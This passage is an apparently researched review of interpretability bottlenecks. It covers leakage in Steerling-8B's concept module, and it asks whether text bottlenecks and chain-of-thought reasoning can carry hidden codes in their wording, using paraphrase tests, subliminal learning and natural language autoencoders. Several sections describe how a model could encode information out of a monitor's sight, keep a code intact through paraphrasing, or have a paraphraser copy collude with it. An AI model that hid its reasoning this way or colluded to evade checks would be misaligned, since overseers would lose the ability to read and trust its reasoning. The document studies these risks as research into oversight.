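- k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ, the known part. Each kᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for one of the named concepts, and Kᵢ is the vector the model has learned for that concept.
- û = Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ, the unknown part. It has the same form, but its 101,196 concepts have no labels, and the model works out for itself what they represent.
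- ε = h − k̂ − û, the residual, which is whatever the other two fail to reproduce.

Unlike the vectors in concept embedding models, the vectors Kᵢ are the same for every text. The input can affect the known part only through the scores kᵢ, so any leakage in that part comes through soft scores.

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the usual loss for predicting masked tokens. The concept loss compares each passage's labels with the probability that the concept appears at least once in the passage. This probability is 1 − Π(1 − kᵢ), where the product runs over the passage's masked tokens. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts that are present according to the labels, which pushes the residual towards zero. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, to stop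 the unknown part from repeating what the known part contains. The last two losses adjust only the unknown part.

Guide Labs also tried to limit leakage directly. As in joint training, the error on the tokens can lead the scores to carry information beyond their concepts. The team therefore replaced k̂ with a version computed from the true labels, at every training step at first and at half of the steps later. The share of these steps fell to zero in a final phase of 150 billion tokens, because a model in use has no true labels. The protection therefore ends before anyone uses the model. Test runs on a smaller model suggest that the replacement matters. Phasing out the true labels early did not affect capability, but the match between concept vectors and concept names stalled near 2.6 on a five-point scale instead of reaching about 3.7.

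### A layer that sorts information without blocking it

The final linear layer receives the sum of the three parts. Substituting the definition of the residual gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

As long as the residual is kept, the final layer receives the same hidden state as it would without the concept module, regardless of the concepts' names or the accuracy of their scores. The module sorts the information into three parts but lets all of it through, so it is not a bottleneck in the strict sense. The paper states this identity in an appendix on the residual.

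Guide Labs did not always preserve the sum during training. It substituted true concepts, and it also randomly set some of the residual's values to zero, which encourages the model to rely on the other two parts. The concept module can therefore shape what the model learns, but it cannot guarantee that an output of the finished model depends on named concepts.

Because of the identity, if someone raises a score kᵢ and the program then recomputes the residual, the residual cancels the change, so the edit works only if the residual keeps its old value. To steer the model, Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden states at several layers. After the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts did not activate at any strength, so the team added short training phases to teach the model to respond. With the full final phase, the average presence of the target concept in the generated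 text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. As with the concept neurons in Llama3-8B, these steering results do not measure how much a concept contributes when nobody is steering.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design that had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the final layer. That was a strict bottleneck in form, although the unknown part, û, could still carry unnamed information. Guide Labs later compared the two versions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The team kept the residual.

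### Results across model sizes

Guide Labs trained the diffusion design and an ordinary left-to-right design, each with and without the concept module. The underlying networks ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters. The compute budgets for the models with concepts ran from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 31, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of these budgets, so comparing it with the smaller models is a demanding test of their trend.

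The team tracked four measures. Concept loss and independence loss are the training errors described above, computed on new text. Known concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5, given by a language model, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector favours match the concept's name. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that does not come from the residual:

(|k̂·W| + |û·W|) / (|k̂·W| + |û·W| + |ε·W|)

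Here W is the row of weights for that token in the final layer.

All four measures improved with compute in both designs. Guide Labs fitted a curve m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β) to each, where C is compute and e is the value the measure approaches as compute grows. These curves explain 49% to 75% of the variation among the trained models (R²). Curves that treat parameter count and training tokens as separate variables explain 62% to 94%. The table compares predictions from both types of curve with the measured values for Steerling-8B after its final phase of training.

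| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Concept contribution is the measure closest to the question of bypassing. The compute curve predicted that 8.5% of the score would come from the residual, but the actual figure was 12.4%. For the diffusion models, the compute curve approaches 1, which would mean that the residual eventually contributes nothing. The other curve levels off at 0.864 (90% interval 0.852 to 0.882), so the residual would still contribute about 14% however large the model became. That curve fits the smaller models much better, but neither is precise enough to show whether the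 residual's contribution would fall to zero.

The result for independence also depends on the choice of curve. Guide Labs emphasise that Steerling-8B had less overlap than the curve based on compute predicted. But its overlap was two and a half times what the curve based on parameters and tokens predicted, and that curve again fitted the smaller models better. The independence loss also changed a great deal during training. It stayed low for most of the main run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7 and was 1.91 when the run ended. It fell to 1.55 after the final phase, which used a revised penalty, and rose to 2.86 after further training to follow instructions.

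Guide Labs attribute the late rise to heavier masking and less frequent use of the true labels, and report that it did not appear in their small test runs. Even so, the smaller diffusion models mostly scored between 5 and 20 at the end of training, so overlap by this measure fell with size.

Ismail and colleagues had earlier compared three sizes of each design. They expected that larger networks might have more capacity "to route around bottlenecks", but independence improved with size, while the accuracy of concept detection stayed flat. At every size, the probes they trained to detect the named concepts did better on the concept part of the hidden state than on the rest. This suggests that the concept part remains the better source of information about those concepts, but the rest may still contain plenty of it.

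### What the measures leave out

Concept contribution combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, and it counts large contributions as important even when they don't affect which word the model chooses. Suppose a model has to continue "Shares in the company" with either "rose" or "fell".

| | "rose" | "fell" |
|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown concepts | 6 | 6 |
| Residual | 1 | −1 |
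| Total score | 8 | 6 |
| Concept contribution | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The concept contribution is almost the same as Steerling-8B's. If these are the only two candidates, the model gives "rose" a probability of 88%. The named concepts supply one eighth of each score, but the preference for "rose" comes entirely from the residual. The example does not show that Steerling-8B works this way, but a contribution of 0.876 would not rule it out.

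In one test, Guide Labs compressed the table of unlabelled concept vectors in a smaller model to save memory. Concept contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the alignment of the known concepts stayed the same. A rise in concept contribution may therefore mean that the model is using its unlabelled concepts more.

The scaling curves are for the combined figure only, and so is the "over 84%" in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the model's weights. But the split is easy to compute with a notebook in Guide Labs' published code, which divides each token's score into known, unknown and residual contributions. Running it on different models would show whether the known share grows with size.

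Unlabelled concepts can still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets an unknown concept by finding the words its vector promotes most strongly. But names chosen after training can be wrong, as in *Gated Concept Adapters*, and there are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones.

Removing part of the hidden state gives stronger evidence of how much the model relies on it than adding up contributions does. When Guide Labs dropped the residual from the finished model, accuracy changed little on several benchmarks, so the model seems not to need the residual much for those tasks. But the test left all 101,196 unknown concepts in place, and average accuracy can hide an effect on a few unusual inputs. Removing the unknown concepts as well would give better evidence of how much the model relies on named concepts.

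The independence loss measures only linear overlap, which Guide Labs justify on the grounds that the final layer adds the parts linearly. That is a good reason to use the loss to check that the same information isn't counted twice. But a low loss doesn't show that the unknown part contains no information about the named concepts, since two variables can be nonlinearly related and still have zero covariance. The loss also depends on the length of the vectors. If û were half as long throughout, the loss would fall to a quarter, although û would contain the same information. A decline across model sizes could therefore partly reflect shorter vectors.

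A concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of accurate detection because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. If a typical passage had ten labels and all concepts were equally common, a model that ignored the text and always predicted the average frequency would score about 0.003. The AUC of 96.2% in Guide Labs' announcement is better evidence, since a model can't raise its AUC merely by predicting that most concepts are absent, but even accurate scores can leak information beyond the named concepts.

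Alignment measures which words a concept's vector promotes, but not what makes the concept's score rise. Guide Labs give the example of a variable named "sports" that might also encode gender. Its calculated effect on the output would still be correct, but its name would be incomplete. They call this a failure of semantic faithfulness. None of the four measures tests for it directly or estimates I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the output once the true concepts are known.

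The trend may have causes other than capability. Every model in the study used the same list of concepts, so the concept module made up about 89% of the smallest network that had one but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs note that the smallest models cannot make full use of such a large module. Some of the improvement with size may come from this imbalance shrinking, in which case the improvement would slow as models grew further.

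The models in the study are also far less capable than frontier models. Steerling-8B scored 46.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before instruction training. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, scored 45.9%. Steerling-8B used less compute, which supports Guide Labs' case that the module reduces performance only slightly. But the trend provides little evidence about models that can plan or recognise that someone is inspecting them.

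### Other comparisons between models

Sun and colleagues built their text classifier on several language models, including GPT-2 and the newer and much larger Gemma2-2B. The table gives the accuracy of the bottleneck version, with automatic concept correction, and of an ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model.

| Test accuracy (%) | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with bottleneck | 90.7 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 99.2 |
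| GPT-2 without | 91.5 | 97.6 | 94.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemma2-2B with bottleneck | 96.2 | 98.6 | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Gemma2-2B without | 96.1 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 99.3 |

The bottleneck lowers GPT-2's accuracy on three datasets and Gemma2-2B's on only one. The bottlenecked Gemma2-2B's two-point lead over the ordinary version on Yelp is suspect, because the ordinary Gemma2-2B did worse there than the ordinary GPT-2, which suggests a poorly tuned baseline. On the other datasets, the gap between the bottlenecked and ordinary versions still narrows or stays about the same from GPT-2 to Gemma2-2B.

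A smaller gap fits both expectations, since the larger model may recognise the concepts better or may put more information about the label into their scores. There is reason to suspect the second in this design, because automatic concept correction seems to make each neuron's activation depend on the predicted label, and a stronger model predicts the label more accurately.

In the earlier example of a favourable review that complains about the price, a 20% chance of a negative label put the "Overpriced" neuron near 0.12. If a stronger model gave a 2% chance instead, the neuron would settle near 0.01. The complaint would almost disappear from the scores because the model had become better at predicting the label. Sun and colleagues did not measure leakage in either model, and they did not report results for Gemma2-2B without the correction. Those results would help to separate the two explanations.

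Their text generators provide even less evidence. Average steerability over the four datasets rises from 78% with Mistral-7B to about 85% with Llama3-8B and about 90% with Llama2-13B. But the first two models are almost the same size, so the differences may come from how the underlying models were trained.

### An experiment that could decide between the two expectations

A decisive experiment would plant two signals in the same training text, then train models of several sizes on that text with the same concept labels. One signal would match a named concept. In restaurant reviews, for example, a made-up phrase could always mean that the room was quiet and could raise the rating. The other signal would match no concept, like the blank space that revealed the coin toss, and the experimenters would assign it at random so that the true concepts contained no information about it. Both signals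 must be easy enough for the smallest model to learn. Otherwise larger models would seem to leak more only because they had learned more.

The experimenters would use the signal that matches a concept to test whether larger models need the bypass less. At each model size, they would replace the unlabelled parts of the hidden state with their averages and measure how much the phrase's effect on the rating weakened. If larger models route more of that effect through the "quiet room" concept, it should weaken less as size increases.

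The random signal tests whether stronger encoders pack more information into the named scores. Because the experimenters planted the signal, they could estimate how many bits the scores reveal about it once the true concepts are known. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* found that such estimates depend heavily on the choice of classifier, the noise and the amount of data, so all three should be the same at every model size. A version with hard scores would be a control, since its leakage should fall as models grow.

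Both tests are needed because a model's concept scores can contain little leakage even when the model doesn't use them to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared concepts-task leakage (CTL) across several image-model designs but didn't vary model size. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

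There are two simpler checks for models without a side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. With planted signals, that predictor's accuracy is known, so if the surplus grows with model size, leakage is growing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a shuffled-label test, which retrains the model on concept labels that no longer match the inputs. If larger encoders score further above chance on this test, they are getting better at using the concept scores to carry information other than the named concepts.

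As a first step, Guide Labs could compute the known, unknown and residual contributions separately for the models in their existing study, which would require no new training. They also have about 400 million tokens labeled individually with concepts, which they used to train the model's response to steering. On that text, they could compare how well the true concepts and the model's own scores predict the next token, to estimate leakage through the known scores at each model size.

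## When the bottleneck is ordinary text, what can the wording carry?

Words are discrete, so a text bottleneck resembles a concept bottleneck with hard scores, which have only two possible values. But a writer can express most meanings in many ways, and the choice of wording can carry information beyond the meaning itself.

### Three bits in a choice of phrase

Suppose one model, the writer, summarises restaurant reviews, and a second model, the receiver, predicts the rating from the summary alone. The writer has eight ways to report good food, such as "the food was good" and "they cook well". Three yes-or-no facts have eight possible combinations, so the writer could use a different phrase for each. The phrasing could then record whether the review names a certain chain, whether the visit fell on a weekend and whether the customer had booked, while a person would learn only that the food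 was good.

A choice among eight phrasings can carry at most three bits. If the writer uses one phrasing 90% of the time and the other seven equally often, the choice can carry at most 0.75 bits. If the writer chooses at random, the phrasing carries no information about the review.

Language models can hide a message in fluent text, so natural-sounding prose may still contain one. Whether a model learns to do this without anyone intending it depends largely on how it is trained.

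### A writer that never learns from the receiver

In Caption Bottleneck Models, Cagliyan and colleagues never use the receiver's errors to update the writer, so the two cannot develop a shared code. For most datasets the writer is Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small, openly available model. It describes each image five times, following a fixed prompt that lists attributes such as colour, shape and texture. The receiver, a RoBERTa classifier, averages its scores over the five captions.

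The wording can still reveal the class by accident. The program replaces class names in the captions with a neutral phrase such as "the object". If the writer recognises some bird species more readily than others, and so names them more often, the frequency of this phrase is a clue to the species.

The checks that Cagliyan and colleagues ran would probably miss such a clue. To find out what the classifier relies on, they deleted phrases from the captions and measured how far the correct class's score fell. But they first discarded filler words such as "image" and "appears", where a habit of style might show. In another test, they added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to each caption, and accuracy on the 20 most error-prone classes rose by 12 to 14 points. The phrases were ranked by their effect on the same classifier, so accuracy would rise whether the classifier responds to their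 meaning or to their wording. The team did not report a paraphrase test.

Captions gave lower accuracy than the best image-based concept bottlenecks on most datasets in the comparison. On the bird photographs, accuracy was 76.9% with captions and 86.7% with the best image-based bottleneck. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs from 1,000 classes, the figures were 73.9% and 83.7%. The gap was widest for flowers, at 84.2% against 99.2%, while captions did slightly better for food. The designs use different image models, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of using text.

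### A writer trained by the receiver's errors

*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) uses the classifier's errors to train the model that writes the text. This is normally difficult because training requires calculating how a slight change would affect the error, and a choice of word can't change slightly. During training, the classifier therefore receives a weighted mixture of word vectors in place of each word. The weights can change slightly, so the error can be traced back through the mixture to adjust the model that writes the text. After training, that model writes ordinary words.

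With only this pressure, the text degenerated into repetition. For a photograph of a flycatcher, the model wrote a string of twos, and for a lynx it repeated the word "when". To prevent this, Yamaguchi and Nishida use a frozen copy of the original captioning model to describe each training image. They penalize the model being trained when it gives that description a low probability. With the penalty, the model described the lynx as a furry feline walking in the woods at night.

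Sheffield and colleagues, who proposed conditions for counting tokens as an interpretable bottleneck, would probably reject this design even though its final output is plain English. They exclude tokens if training treated them as continuous quantities and adjusted them through later stages of the model, because those adjustments don't have to correspond to anything a person would understand.

By default, the classifier receives both the text and the image's vectors, but Yamaguchi and Nishida also tested a version that receives only the text. The table shows this text-only version's accuracy on ImageNet with text generated by BLIP and by the larger LLaVA.

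| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | BLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, frozen writer | 10.0 | 64.0 |
| Text only, trained writer | 18.3 | 71.4 |
| Text and image, trained writer | 67.8 | 73.0 |

If the model writing the text is good enough, the text contains nearly everything the classifier needs. When BLIP writes it, withholding the image lowers the classifier's score by almost 50 points. The drop is 1.6 points with LLaVA, and 0.7 and 1.9 points with two newer versions of LLaVA.

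Training the writer raised LLaVA's text-only accuracy by 7.4 points. The writer's descriptions may have become more informative, or it may have started to signal the class through its choice of words. Automatic scores for relevance to the image and for fluency both improved, which favours the first explanation. But they don't rule out the second, because the writer could signal the class by choosing between equally apt words without changing either score.

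Replacing the model-written descriptions gives better evidence. When Yamaguchi and Nishida gave the classifier bird descriptions written by people, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.2%. A classifier that depended on a private code should have done worse, because human descriptions would not contain one. With random words, accuracy fell to 44.4%, so the text did matter. Both tests used the version that also takes the image as input, and a text-only classifier might respond differently.

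### Answering without the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, turn chain of thought into a strict bottleneck. A language model reads a question and writes a limited amount of reasoning, between 50 and 150 tokens. The question is then gone, and the same model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. ("Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text.) The reward is

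R = ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′)

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer, and π′ is the probability from an untrained copy with its own reasoning. For each question the model writes several versions of its reasoning, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

The receiver's errors therefore shape the text through the reward. The receiver also learns from the reward and shares all its weights with the writer. These conditions favour a private code, because the writer and receiver can each adapt to how the other uses the text.

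The table compares Llama 3.1 8B before training, after Markovian training, and after the same training with the question still visible when it answers.

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Reasoning only | Reasoning and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
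| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |

Hiding the question lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, and by 13.2 on MMLU. The text also became more useful to a human reader. Before training, the model listed the numbers in a sum and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them one at a time and wrote down each running total.

Viteri and colleagues argue that a code is unlikely for two main reasons. One is a penalty on the writer for departing from the habits of the untrained model. This makes a code costly but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a question has eight possible answers, and the untrained model uses eight phrasings equally often. A writer that always picks the phrasing assigned to the correct answer departs from the untrained model by ln 8, or about 2.08. The penalty has a weight of 0.1, so this costs about 0.21. A receiver that would otherwise have to guess gains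 up to 2.08 in log-probability, ten times as much. (The rewards are rescaled during training, so the comparison is rough.)

The other reason is that the model cannot solve a hard problem while reading the question. It needs the written steps to reach the answer, and it can't encode an answer it does not yet have. This argument is persuasive for an 8-billion-parameter model adding 15 numbers. A stronger model might know the answer before it writes anything, and could pass it on in any form. Viteri and colleagues accept that a model could work this way in principle. They claim only that the reasoning is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

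They also damaged the reasoning by deleting words, cutting off either end or replacing characters. On ARC-Challenge, the Markovian model lost 25 points more accuracy than the version that could still see the question. The difference was 11 points on SVAMP and about 5 on GSM8K, while on the arithmetic problems the Markovian model lost slightly less than the other version. These tests show that the answers depend on the text, but not whether they depend on its meaning or its wording, because deleting a word removes both.

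### Rewording the text

A paraphrase test separates the two by changing the wording and keeping the meaning. Another model rewords the text before the receiver gets it, and the experimenters measure how far performance falls. In the restaurant example, a paraphraser destroys all three bits if it picks one of the eight phrasings at random or always uses the same one. But if it replaces each phrasing with its own fixed counterpart, all three bits survive, and a receiver trained on the reworded summaries can learn the new code.

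Even a perfect paraphraser preserves some hidden information. If the writer mentions parking only when a review names the chain, the reworded summary still mentions parking, which reveals that the review named the chain. The order of the facts may survive too. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses paraphrases that keep the exact meaning and roughly the same number of words, so a signal in the length of the text would also get through.

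Sheffield and colleagues note that a model's reasoning could carry a code in the meanings themselves, for instance if "good" secretly meant "bad". They think it unlikely that a model would stumble on a sophisticated code of this kind. They also suggest a stronger paraphraser that removes whatever has no clear meaning for people. If a 20-digit number appeared in the reasoning with no obvious origin, the paraphraser could replace it with a random one.

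Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model could reason in a code for many steps and then state the result openly. Rewording the finished text would leave that result intact, so the paraphraser has to intervene after every step or every few steps. Even then, a code the model rarely used would hardly change average performance.

Performance can also drop after rewording for reasons other than the loss of a hidden message. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded exam questions, which contain no message from one model to another, and two models lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy. Paraphrasers also make mistakes. Sheffield and colleagues cite work in which rewording moderately lowered performance, partly because it removed words that expressed doubt. A useful control would be to reword human-written texts in the same way and count only the additional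 loss on the model's texts.

### Translating it or changing the receiver

Translating a text into another language and back rewords it more thoroughly than paraphrasing does. Many choices between English synonyms, word orders and punctuation marks have no counterpart in German or Japanese, so they disappear. Names, numbers and the selection of facts survive, and the order of the facts often does too. A poor translation also damages the meaning, so a drop is as ambiguous as in the paraphrase test. Translation appears to be the least used of these tests.

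Replacing the receiver with an unrelated model while keeping the text the same tests whether other models can understand it. Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's reasoning about GSM8K problems to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As Llama's training progressed, its texts became more helpful to all three models as well as to Llama itself. They argue that GPT-2 is too small to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

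This is good evidence that much of the improvement lies in ordinary language. But the gains could rise together without being equal, and any part that only Llama could use would be in addition to the shared gain. The result is also weak evidence about how the answer was produced, since even GPT-2 can copy a number from the last line of a solution.

An unrelated receiver can also respond to the same surface cues as the original one. If cheerful phrasing tends to accompany high ratings, most language models will predict higher ratings from cheerful text. And if the experimenters train the new receiver on the writer's texts, it may learn the same code that the experimenters hoped to expose.

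### Training on paraphrased reasoning

The reasoning of a large chatbot is harder to test, because the model that writes it also continues from it. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, reports an experiment at Anthropic that avoids this problem by training new models on the text. The experiment used 10,000 correct solutions to mathematics problems, including the reasoning, from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, with instructions to standardise the style. Roger then fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the original or the paraphrased reasoning.

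If the original reasoning depended on a code in its wording, a model that learned from paraphrases should do worse than one that learned from the original text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Roger's estimates imply a gap of only about 1.4 points between the two, while removing the reasoning altogether lowered the score by more than 50.

Roger also estimated how much a code could be contributing. If the paraphrases broke at least a fifth of the links between wording and later reasoning, the code would contribute at most five times the gap, or about 7 points. Roger calls this a rough sketch. It assumes that performance falls in proportion to the number of broken links, which may not hold, because a code might need only a few of the links.

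Several variations gave similar results. Performance was slightly lower when Claude paraphrased the solutions in separate chunks, which made the style less consistent. Randomly deleting 5% of the words reduced performance slightly and deleting 20% reduced it much more, but the losses were about the same for original and paraphrased reasoning. Roger also trained a model to count to 3,000 before answering. It performed poorly, so the reasoning does not help merely by providing more tokens to compute with.

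A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still reasoning, so that it never continues from its own wording. Roger found this test hard to interpret because asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered accuracy by 7 points. An unfamiliar format can therefore lower accuracy by as much as the effect the test is meant to detect.

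Training on paraphrases avoids that problem, but the new model can still learn any code that survives paraphrasing. The paraphraser also came from the same family as the writer, though Roger thought it very unlikely that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would recognise and preserve a code used by its successor. The solutions came from a model with a large token budget, and a tighter budget would create more pressure to pack information into the wording.

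Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, describes a repeat of the test using 9,000 mathematics transcripts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. The models trained on original and paraphrased reasoning again performed very similarly on an internal mathematics benchmark. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning on such tasks. The transcripts came from an earlier version of the model that had completed most of its reinforcement learning.

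Both experiments concern mathematics, where each step has to follow from the last and a model can imitate the many worked solutions people have written. They provide less evidence about tasks in which a model weighs people's intentions or plans a long project.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from training text that has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model receives a prompt that makes it obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Although the sequences never mention cats, a student model trained on them sometimes takes on the obsession and names the cat as its favourite animal.

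Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another team reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests the numbers don't contain a message that any reader could learn to decode. More likely, when two models start from the same weights, the adjustments that make the student imitate the teacher's numbers also move it towards the teacher's other habits.

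The 2026 paper's title attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect depends on the training method as well as the data. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. It therefore leaves open what happens inside GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

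In a text bottleneck, the risk of subliminal learning depends on how the receiver learns. A frozen receiver that takes a summary as input does not update its weights, so subliminal learning cannot affect it. The caption classifier does train on the writer's texts, but the classifier (RoBERTa) and the writer (Qwen) have different base models. In Markovian training, the writer and receiver are the same model, and the receiver learns from the writer's text. Viteri and colleagues did not test for subliminal learning, and their set-up differs from Cloud's because it rewards correct answers instead of imitation of a teacher.

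Subliminal learning also shows a limit of the tests. A paraphraser can do little with a meaningless list of numbers, though it could replace them with random ones. An unrelated receiver would miss the signal, because only models closely related to the writer pick it up. A more informative test would train a related receiver and an unrelated one of similar ability on the same texts, then compare them. If the related one learned more, it might be using such a signal, or the writer's style might simply be easier for it to imitate.

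Roger's experiment meets the conditions for subliminal learning, because the model trained on the original reasoning had the same base as the model that wrote it. Any benefit from subliminal learning should have widened the gap between the two versions. The gap was small, so subliminal learning cannot have helped much with solving mathematics problems.

### Wording and model capability

No published study appears to have measured whether more capable models put more hidden information into their wording. A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that compare sensitivity to paraphrase across models of different capability. In November 2026, Sheffield and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well current models keep their performance when their reasoning is reworded, and they urged developers to measure this.

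The two Anthropic experiments come closest to a comparison. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference in either the 2025 or the 2026 experiment, although the later model was much stronger. But the experiments used different paraphrasers and benchmarks, so a small change between them would not be visible. Roger repeated the earlier experiment with four weaker base models, and paraphrasing again made little difference. However, the same model wrote all the text, so only the models learning from it varied.

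Stronger models could make codes either less or more useful. The results with BLIP and LLaVA suggest that a better writer can put more of the relevant information into plain language, which leaves less for a code to add. But a stronger writer can also choose from more phrasings, and a stronger receiver can detect subtler differences between them. Sheffield and colleagues also mention the argument that a narrow bottleneck could encourage codes, because a model limited to a few tokens benefits from making each one carry as much as possible. They are unsure whether this outweighs the arguments on the other side.

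The style of the text is also changing. Mythos Preview's reasoning was consistently in ordinary, understandable language. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Dense text doesn't necessarily contain hidden information, and an expert may be able to read it, but it makes the paraphrase test harder to run. A weaker model used as the paraphraser may misunderstand the jargon and lose part of the meaning, which would look like evidence of a code. A copy of the model under test would understand the text better, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that it might collude with the original and preserve what it was supposed to remove.

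## What happens when a frontier model's hidden states are translated into text and back?

The text bottlenecks described so far summarise something outside the model, such as an image or a pupil's answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead summarises a model's own hidden states. One language model describes a hidden state in English, and a second rebuilds the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state closely matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three of Anthropic's models: the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, and the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

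The model under study doesn't use the description, so an NLA is a tool for reading that model's hidden states. The text is still a strict bottleneck between the NLA's two halves, and this bottleneck leaks if the text gives the second half information that a person reading it would not notice.

### The round trip

The first half, the activation verbalizer (AV), is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the hidden state h replaces one token's vector, and it writes a description z that is four or five short passages long. The second half, the activation reconstructor (AR), is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its last hidden state into an estimate of h.

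If h came from the end of the earlier review, which mentioned superb dumplings and a loud room, the verbalizer might write "restaurant review, praise for the food followed by a complaint about noise". The reconstructor then has to recover h from that description alone.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where the average runs over many hidden states and the descriptions the verbalizer writes for them. All hidden states are first scaled to length 1. To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained,

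FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. If guessing h̄ every time gave an average error of 0.5 and the round trip gave 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The description would then have conveyed enough to remove 70% of the error. The FVE does not show what the other 30% contains, which could be trivial or could be the very thing an inspector is looking for.

### A warm start and a penalty

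Training two plain copies of the model was unstable. The model had never received a hidden state from a deep layer in place of a word, so the verbalizer produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin instead with a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is usually about 0.3 to 0.4.

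Opus 4.5 receives only the passage, not the hidden state, so its summaries are guesses about what the model is computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces the verbalizer's reward when its word probabilities move away from those it had at the end of the warm start.

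FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and the three Claude NLAs finished training with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

### Why a good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The loss does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. Anthropic's general-audience announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that the text is sufficient to identify the hidden state, which it could do without describing it.

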